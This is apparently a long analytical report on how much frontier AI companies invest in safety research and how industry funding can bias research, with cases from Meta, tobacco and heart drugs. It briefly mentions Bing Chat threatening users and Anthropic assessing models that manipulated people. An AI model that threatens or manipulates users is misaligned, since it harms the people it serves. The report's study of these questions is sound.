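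One commenter on Finke's post noted that he had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety posts appear, so he may have mistaken a change of website for a change of priorities. Another pointed out that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers the share of its publications that concern safety. The most serious objection was that leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable.

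Publishing a larger share of its safety research than of its capability research can make a company look much more focused on safety than it is. For example, a company might complete 100 capability projects and 10 safety projects, so safety makes up 9% of its completed projects. If it publishes eight of the safety projects but only 10 of the capability projects, because the rest would help competitors, safety makes up 44% of its publications. If a rival did the same work and published the same eight safety projects but half of its capability projects, safety would make up 14% of its publications.

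These three measures can't be combined or compared directly. Anthropic measured computing power at one company in one week, Olson estimated staff across the industry, and Finke counted publications over several years. Studying the inner workings of a small model may take very little computing power, while training a new frontier model takes an enormous amount, so a company could devote 10% of its research staff to safety but only 2% of its research computing power. None of the measures shows how much money the companies spend or whether the research was good.

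Anthropic's figure is still useful as a baseline. If the company publishes it every month under fixed definitions, and outsiders can check it, the company would find it hard to explain away a sudden drop. The figure is also close to the 5% share that Gan's model of the race starts from, although Gan's is a share of all computing power.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, October 2026). An S-1 is the registration statement a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it can sell shares to the American public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so it should be more candid than a blog post.

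Anthropic's S-1 filing shows that the company can afford far more safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of that, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Its share offering in November raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the S-1 cover cash, profit and computing commitments, but don't include a figure for safety spending. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety. Investors therefore can't rely on the usual accounts to find out whether Anthropic is cutting its safety budget.

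Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. He says the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. His reading is critical, but it describes the same competitive pressure that Trout blames for underinvestment in safety.

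Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from shareholders who want less safety spending. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. The founders also hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors can't outvote them.

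Anthropic's structure allows it to spend on safety but doesn't require any particular amount. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shareholders will struggle to stop the founders from setting a large safety budget, but nobody outside the company has a clear right to object if the founders change their minds.

### Promises that companies took back

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety funding in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said that over the next four years it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team.

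Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%. Sources who knew the team's work told him that the company had repeatedly turned down its researchers' requests for chips and had never set out clearly how to calculate the 20%.

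OpenAI responded that it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to help it meet its safety goals. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. A few months later, Altman wrote that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

The second promise differs from the first in two ways, despite sounding similar. The first set aside a fixed amount of computing power, so if OpenAI's supply grew tenfold, the team's share would fall from 20% to 2%. The amount promised in the second appears to grow with the company. But "safety efforts" could include filters on the finished product and routine testing before release, which a company would probably pay for anyway. The Superalignment team was supposed to do long-term research with little immediate commercial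 value, which companies have the least reason to fund. Without a fixed definition or an outside check, nobody could establish whether OpenAI kept either promise, and the researchers who had relied on the first had no way to enforce it.

Under its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The revised policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

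The company argued that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research at all if they stopped while others carried on. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, because a company that stopped for two years would be studying obsolete models. But a company could use the same argument to excuse almost any retreat from a demanding safety promise, since it can always say that it must stay near the frontier to do good research.

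A firm pause commitment gives managers a commercial reason to pay for safety research, because a late safety project can hold up a product. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion a month from its next model but can't release it until its researchers have solved a particular safety problem. Paying $100 million to solve the problem a month sooner would be worthwhile. If the company can release the model anyway, the research has to compete for funding with everything else in the budget.

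Public planning has replaced part of what Anthropic gave up. The revised policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) also published a Public Benefit Report, which it intends to produce every year. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote of its progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Published goals make it easier for outsiders to notice when the company misses one, but Anthropic still sets the goals and can revise them.

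### Should safety researchers stay?

If companies can withdraw their support so easily, safety researchers have to decide whether to keep working for them. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. Benton, who had left the company's safety team shortly before, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that many of his former colleagues wanted to do the right thing but felt trapped in a race.

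A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public does. But he argued that in-house safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned about motivated reasoning, saying that for years he had played down the dangers of his own research so that he could keep doing work he loved.

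Bengio offered an alternative employer in LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but wrote that it lacked time and people. He too has an interest in the answer, because an exodus from the companies would help LawZero recruit.

In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a broader attack on Anthropic's reputation. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. The organisers published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and by 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including several Nobel laureates. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories also included Thomas Wolf of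 the AI company Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People who agree on little else could endorse the charge of hypocrisy, so their signatures don't show what they think Anthropic's safety staff should do. But if customers and officials trust Anthropic because respected safety researchers work there, those researchers may be helping the company to grow faster as well as making its models safer.

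Anthropic rejects this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's written principles for Claude, which describe its strategy as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies among the leaders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, which, if true, makes it very important that careful people are among them.

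In the same essay, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said he believes AI can be built safely and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees about how much time this would take. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement.

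Much of the argument about staying depends on that disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks good if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if they are much harder. In the first case, another skilled researcher inside the company could make the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one. In the second, the same researcher would add little to a doomed project and would do more good by helping to slow it down.

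The effect of leaving also depends on who fills the job. If a company can hire an equally good replacement, a departure does little harm to its safety work and gives an outside organisation another expert. If it can't, its next models get less scrutiny, and it will probably release them anyway. A wave of resignations would also tend to remove the people who worry most, leaving fewer employees who might object to a dangerous decision. Staff who remain can put pressure on their employers. According to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. This is modest evidence of influence, because endorsing a request to the government is much easier for a company than slowing down.

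Benton chose to join METR, where he could keep studying frontier companies without working for one. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers who leave a company can speak more freely about it, but the company still decides how much of the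 evidence they can see and publish.

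## How a funder can bias research without fraud

A company can make the published evidence about its products look better than the truth even when every paper is accurate. It decides which studies its staff run and which results they may publish, and it can choose which outsiders to help. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this happens. Most of their cases come from social media, where leaks and hearings have exposed much of what companies do internally. They picked the cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases are evidence that each kind of bias is possible, but not of how common it is.

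### Research the company does itself

The simplest method is to keep an unwelcome result inside the company. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had manipulated research to cover up dangers to its users, including children who used its virtual reality products (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Five other current and former Meta researchers joined him in the disclosure. Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers* (2025) reports their allegation that, after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021, its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety studies. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta has responded that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

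A letter published by Senator Blackburn's office cites guidance that Meta's researchers should not ask teenagers anything that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. If that is accurate, Meta could avoid unwelcome results without deleting any, and whistleblowers would have no findings on those topics to leak.

AI companies can also withhold information about what caused their failures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, an AI browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it, so other developers couldn't learn from the causes of this public failure.

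A company can also publish its good results and leave out the rest. In 2023, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Facebook had banned them in response to a surge in hate speech during the protests of 2020. That surge later subsided on every platform, so some of the fall might have happened without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study in which a measure against hate speech failed. They suspect the company had tried other measures first, but outsiders can't check.

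Suppose a company tests 20 safety measures that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company publishes only one positive result, readers see a sound experiment and cannot know about the other 19.

Researchers can also influence a result through study design, for example by choosing how strong the evidence must be before they count an effect as real. They usually calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and commonly accept results with p below 0.05. But anyone who tests many outcomes will get some low p-values by luck, so a stricter method converts each p-value into a q-value, which accounts for the number of tests.

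Bak-Coleman and colleagues noticed that Meta's researchers had used different rules for statistical significance in different studies. One study of Facebook's benefits for well-being used a threshold of p < 0.1, and studies that credited the platform with raising voter turnout used p < 0.05. Experiments that Meta ran jointly with academics on whether Facebook and Instagram had harmed the 2020 US election corrected for the number of tests. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports one of these experiments, in which researchers paid more than 5,000 people to leave Facebook for the six weeks before the vote and compared them with people who left for one week. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce net votes for Trump, with p = 0.015. After correction, q was 0.076, which missed the study's threshold of 0.05. The uncorrected result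 would have met both thresholds that Meta's researchers had used for benefits.

This doesn't show that Meta tilted the election study. The researchers registered their rule before they had the data, and a correction made sense because they were testing eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, another paper from the collaboration, used the same kind of correction. The academics had the final say on the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication. They also reported the possible effect on votes in the summary at the top of the paper, estimating it at 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote in their sample. Gentzkow called that "not tiny" at a seminar, according to Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024). The better complaint is about Meta's studies as a group, because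 a company's published record will be too flattering if its researchers use a loose test for benefits and a strict one for harms, even if each test is defensible by itself.

Other features of the election project are harder to defend. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period and didn't disclose them when the research was published. Reviewers therefore couldn't ask whether users saw less harmful content during the study than they normally would. Six weeks is also a short time if the suspected harm builds up over years. A two-week trial of a chatbot would have the same weakness if users take months to develop delusions.

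### What outsiders study, and what they can see

Companies can fund outside research that is accurate but draws attention to causes of a problem other than their own products. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Inactivity does contribute, but people who hear mostly about exercise may think less about sugar. In a 2015 study, Facebook argued that its users were more responsible for polarization than its algorithm was. An AI company could similarly fund a lot of work on criminals who misuse chatbots and very little on design features that keep vulnerable people talking.

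Researchers with independent funding still need data. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a programme called Social Science One. The academics waited almost two years for the data and had written several papers before they learned that it left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no indication that this was deliberate, but Facebook had little incentive to share the data quickly or to get it right.

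Companies can also share data selectively. In a project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, Meta agreed to give four research teams data on teenage users but barred them from requesting the content the teenagers had seen. Meta's internal research had already found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Even with good methods, the outside teams can't test whether that content does harm.

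### Industrial selection

A company can also bias a field by funding honest researchers whose methods already tend to favor its products. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection and uses a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats as its main example.

In 1979 Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs might prevent heart attacks. He warned that the drugs could sometimes make the irregular beats worse. His group judged drugs by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs reduced irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the faster method. The companies also held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth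 to chair it. Company-funded researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Eventually even researchers without company money were judging the drugs by whether they reduced irregular beats.

In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), showed that irregular beats were the wrong thing to measure, because the drugs reduced them but increased deaths, as Healio's *CAST Trial* summarises. Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion* puts the toll at one death for every 29 patients treated. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

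The companies didn't need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth held the same views before they funded him. Winkle changed his mind after he noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Many industry-funded researchers later played leading roles in CAST, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had been protecting the drugs.

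Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that this could happen even if funding had no effect on anyone's judgement. It has 20 simulated researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. No treatment is better, succeeding 50% of the time while the drug succeeds 45% of the time. But each researcher has a slightly different method, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. The model then repeats these steps:

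1. Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they currently think is better.
2. They share their results with colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by the standard rules of probability.
3. The company pays for extra trials (20 or 100 per researcher, depending on the simulation) by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough.
4. Occasionally a researcher leaves. A newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a researcher who runs many trials.

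Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. The company's money had no such effect if all the researchers started with the same method, because the company could not then select researchers by their method. Differences in method also made the group less accurate when there was no company, so the money made an existing weakness worse.

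In a simpler version with invented numbers, 100 researchers are studying whether a chatbot makes its users delusional, and over a year it does this to 8% of them. Half of the researchers follow users for a year and find the full 8%. The other half survey users after a week, when only 2% show signs of harm. Each researcher studies 75 people per round and reports exactly what they find. The average across all participants is 5%.

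The company now pays each researcher who uses the one-week survey to study another 100 people. Survey researchers therefore study 175 people each, while the others study 75. The survey group supplies 70% of the participants, and the average falls to 3.8%. At the end of the round, half of each group retires, leaving 25 researchers in each. Fifty newcomers then choose a method in proportion to how many people each group has studied, so 35 choose the survey and 15 choose the year-long study. The second round starts with 60 researchers using the survey and 40 using the year-long study.

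| Round | Researchers using the one-week survey (of 100) | Their share of participants | Average harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before company funding | 50 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 70% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 60 | 78% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 69 | 84% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 76 | 88% | 2.7% |

By the fourth round, the average is about a third of the true figure, although nobody has altered a result or even switched methods. Even if the company stopped paying just before the fourth round, 76 researchers would still use the survey, newcomers would keep copying it at about the same rate, and the average would recover only to 3.4%.

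Public money can make the problem worse. Suppose a government agency can pay for 5,000 more participants in the first round and awards the money on merit to the 50 most productive researchers. The company already funds all 50, so each now studies 275 people, and the average falls from 3.8% to 3.3%. If the agency ignored company-funded work when it judged productivity, all 100 researchers would rank equally, each could study 50 more people, and the average would rise to 4.1%. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their full model. They add that many of the industry-funded heart researchers also had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research.

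The model leaves out criticism between researchers, which can lead a real field to abandon a bad method, as cardiology did after CAST. But doctors had been using the drugs for about a decade by then, and correcting the mistake took a slow trial that counted deaths. The model also applies to any funder with a preference. A charity that fears AI could bias a field towards alarm by funding only researchers whose tests tend to provoke dangerous behavior.

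### When policy waits for proof

Suppose a regulator in the chatbot example will act if the average reported harm reaches 4%. It would act before the company started paying, but not in any of the four rounds afterwards. The company could avoid action in those rounds without convincing anyone that its chatbot was safe. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly argue that real funding can work for a company just by persuading regulators that scientists still disagree.

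Casper and colleagues argue that industries used demands for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and that the same could happen with AI. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and may not disclose it unless the law requires them to. So a legislature that wants proof of harm before it requires disclosure could wait a very long time.

To avoid this trap, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues recommend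 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, incident reports and independent risk assessments. They expect the burden to be small, partly because leading developers had already promised some of these measures.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, arguing that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. A year later he signed SB 53, which consists largely of process rules. Casper and colleagues don't show that industry-funded research caused the veto, and a governor can sincerely want better evidence. They accept that evidence is indispensable and that a varied group of people is calling for more of it.

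*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that regulators should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching policies. Five of its 17 authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had commercial affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The argument could still be correct, but legislators needed to know about those affiliations.

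### How far the tobacco comparison holds

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for academic research with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as sales fell and the public learned of the link between smoking and cancer, American tobacco companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate closely with public health experts, and they set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the body claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

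Some of the research the tobacco industry funded was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous but funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The grants were also useful in court. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received them.

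Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar pattern in technology companies' funding of AI ethics after public opinion began to turn against them in the late 2010s. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Google itself has argued that funding biases research, when it questioned the work of a group that had criticized it because Oracle, a rival, funded the group.

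Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim technology companies set out to manipulate academia. Litigation forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives, and nothing comparable exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco as their comparison partly because it provokes a strong negative reaction, which made academics more willing to think about conflicts of interest. That may be good teaching, but a reader should discount the reaction when judging the evidence. They concede that many people think technology has benefited society overall, and that its harms are much harder to trace than a smoker's death.

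The comparison with tobacco is even weaker for AI safety research. Frontier AI companies publicise some dangers of their own products, as Anthropic did when it warned investors of existential risk and published its assessment of models that had manipulated people. Tobacco companies also could not profit from finding out exactly how cigarettes killed people, whereas a frontier AI company can profit from research that finds problems if it can fix them and keep selling.

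### What bias would look like in AI safety research

If frontier AI companies are biasing safety research, they are therefore probably doing so by favoring some topics over others, rather than by denying risks. A company can discuss a future catastrophe, or attacks by terrorists using AI, without admitting any fault in the product it sells today. Such warnings may even make the product sound impressive. A study showing that its chatbot had worsened users' delusions would be more awkward for the company, because the users' families might sue. The narrow definition of safety in OpenAI's policy blueprint fits this pattern, although Khan thought it defensible for other reasons.

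Companies would also favor remedies that keep the product on the market. Tobacco companies promoted filters. Social media companies funded research on labels and prompts to discourage users from sharing falsehoods, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues think did little about the problem at scale. In AI, the equivalents might be better training methods and monitoring software, which a company can add without delaying a release for long. These may well be the right remedies, so a preference for them isn't proof of bias. It would be more suspicious if company-funded researchers rarely studied whether to delay or withdraw a model.

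The hardest bias to detect would be overconfidence that the problem is manageable, and some of it could come from the tests used to measure safety. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that many benchmarks meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general capabilities. A company that relied on them would see its safety scores improve whenever it built a more capable model, and might sincerely conclude that its safety work was succeeding.

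Hiring could add to this bias. Researchers who think current methods will probably be enough to control AI systems smarter than people have more reason to join a frontier AI company, and the company has more reason to hire them. Some pessimists never apply, and others resign. The optimists then train newcomers and review their papers. They might be right, but a survey of experts would overstate the case for optimism, because the companies' hiring would have helped decide who became an expert.

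Comparing studies' methods would reveal more than questioning researchers' motives. If company-funded studies of chatbots and delusion usually lasted a week, and independently funded studies lasted a year, readers would have a reason to distrust the average company-funded result without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

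## What studies of industry-funded research have measured

Medical researchers have spent decades comparing company-funded studies with independent ones, and others have begun to count companies' ties to research on social media and AI. This work bears on three separate claims: that industry money is common, that it shifts which topics researchers study, and that it changes what they conclude. People often combine the three when they cite the work as proof that industry money "biases research". A count of grants can only show that the money is common, and showing that it changes conclusions requires comparing how company-funded and independent researchers answer the same question.

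### Medicine: the same drugs under different funders

The best evidence on the conclusions of industry-funded research comes from studies of drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Lundh and four co-authors wrote it for Cochrane, a non-profit network that reviews medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

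Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. For side effects, it had only four papers, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

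Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Poor methods therefore don't explain the gap. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often, so some of the bias probably enters when researchers write up their findings. Quality checks also can't detect trials that a company never published.

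Because companies might simply test better drugs, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same drugs under different funders. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor and tested it against Prozac, made by Eli Lilly. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

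Oostrom found that, across trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with. A simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials therefore mixes real differences between drugs with the effect of sponsorship.

Most of that effect came from selective publication. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the sponsor's advantage shrank. She found no sign that sponsors had gained it through dosage, trial length or choice of patients, although they could have used design features she couldn't observe. The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other norms changed around the same time, so registration may not explain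 the whole decrease.

The amount of industry involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone, compared with 80% of trials that it funded with others. But a company may prefer to fund a trial alone when it is most confident in its drug.

Industry funding doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the independent experiments. Industry-sponsored studies still reached favorable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28 for independent studies, but that difference could be due to chance.

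One possible explanation is that a company needs to know whether a drug works before it pays for human trials. An AI company has a similar reason to want accurate results when it tests a model for its own use, but it has more reason to want favorable results when customers and regulators will read them.

### Social media: ties that papers leave out

Social media is a closer comparison for AI, because researchers there also depend on companies for data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for disclosable ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, meaning past funding, joint work or employment that a journal's rules require an author to declare. The rules covered ties from the previous three to five years, depending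 on the journal.

The study found industry ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% showed any such link in print, in the authors' affiliations, the competing-interest statement or the acknowledgements. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. A reader who relied on the declarations would therefore badly underestimate how common ties are.

The 49% is the share of articles with at least one author who had a tie, not the share of research that companies paid for. Only 21% of authors had a tie. The most common tie was earlier joint work with company staff, which could have been on an unrelated subject. But public records miss a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the articles and found that public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

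Industry support was also highly concentrated. The team measured it in company-years, counting each year in which a company funded or worked with an author, so a year with two companies counted twice. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total, largely because most authors had no ties. If the 21% with ties had shared the support equally, the top 10% would still have held about 48%. But support also varied widely among authors with ties, and one had 33 company-years. Almost every author with six or more articles in the sample had a tie.

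Companies may seek out prominent researchers, or company data may help researchers become prominent. The study can't distinguish between these explanations or show why articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as other articles, on measures from citations to news coverage.

The paper's most dramatic figure is an estimate that about 80% of the articles had an industry tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial saturation" and build it in stages:

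1. They count 194 articles with known ties through authors or editors, which leaves 101.
2. Journals usually keep reviewers anonymous, so they look at 82 reviewers whose names appeared with 49 articles. About 30% of these reviewers had recent ties.
3. They assume that each of the 101 articles had two reviewers, and that anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate as named ones.

On those assumptions, the chance that at least one of two reviewers had a tie is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. That adds about 51 articles and brings the total to roughly 83%. The published estimate is 79.9%, with a range of 74% to 85%.

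This estimate is weaker than the 49% because it includes articles with unidentified reviewers. Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't, and 82 is a small sample. A reviewer's tie also matters less than an author's, since a reviewer who received a Google grant four years ago may have requested only a minor change. The direct counts are based on ties between companies and identified people, and the team checked the funding and employment ties by hand.

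The study also found that industry ties varied by topic. It sorted the articles into five groups by the references they shared. Ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, which often tests whether users will pass on false headlines. They were less common than expected in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from a platform's own design. The groups on mental health, political behavior and social networks had about as many ties as expected.

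This pattern could have arisen because companies preferred research on users' choices to research on their products, or because they funded people who already studied misinformation, without changing anyone's research interests. The study didn't compare conclusions within a topic, so it can't show whether researchers with ties to the companies judged the platforms more favorably.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclosed their own industry ties. West, for example, was senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no money from it, and two of the authors belong to a research center that Microsoft has funded.

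### How common industry ties are in AI research

Industry ties are common in AI research too, though how common depends heavily on what counts as a tie. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, analysed 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced large language models, and found that 28% had at least one author from industry. The yearly share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

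Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper is about. Their measure would count a paper on Finnish grammar with a Google author but miss a university team's paper about Google's chatbot, even if Google had paid for all of it. Company staff alone wrote fewer than 3% of the papers. The field's main association didn't require authors to declare conflicts, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a simple statement or checkbox to the submission process.

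Funding statements give a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas et al., 2025) used the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry funded about 10% of papers between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. Industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are probably too low, because authors sometimes forget to mention funding. The study counts any funder that is neither public nor non-profit as industry, not just the technology giants its title suggests.

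The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses another definition. It puts an asterisk beside a reference if an AI company published the paper or employs more than half of its authors. The asterisk helps readers notice work by companies, but this definition excludes a paper with two OpenAI employees among five authors and a professor's paper that OpenAI funded.

Neither of the large counts has a separate figure for AI safety. The funding data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of who pays for safety research now.

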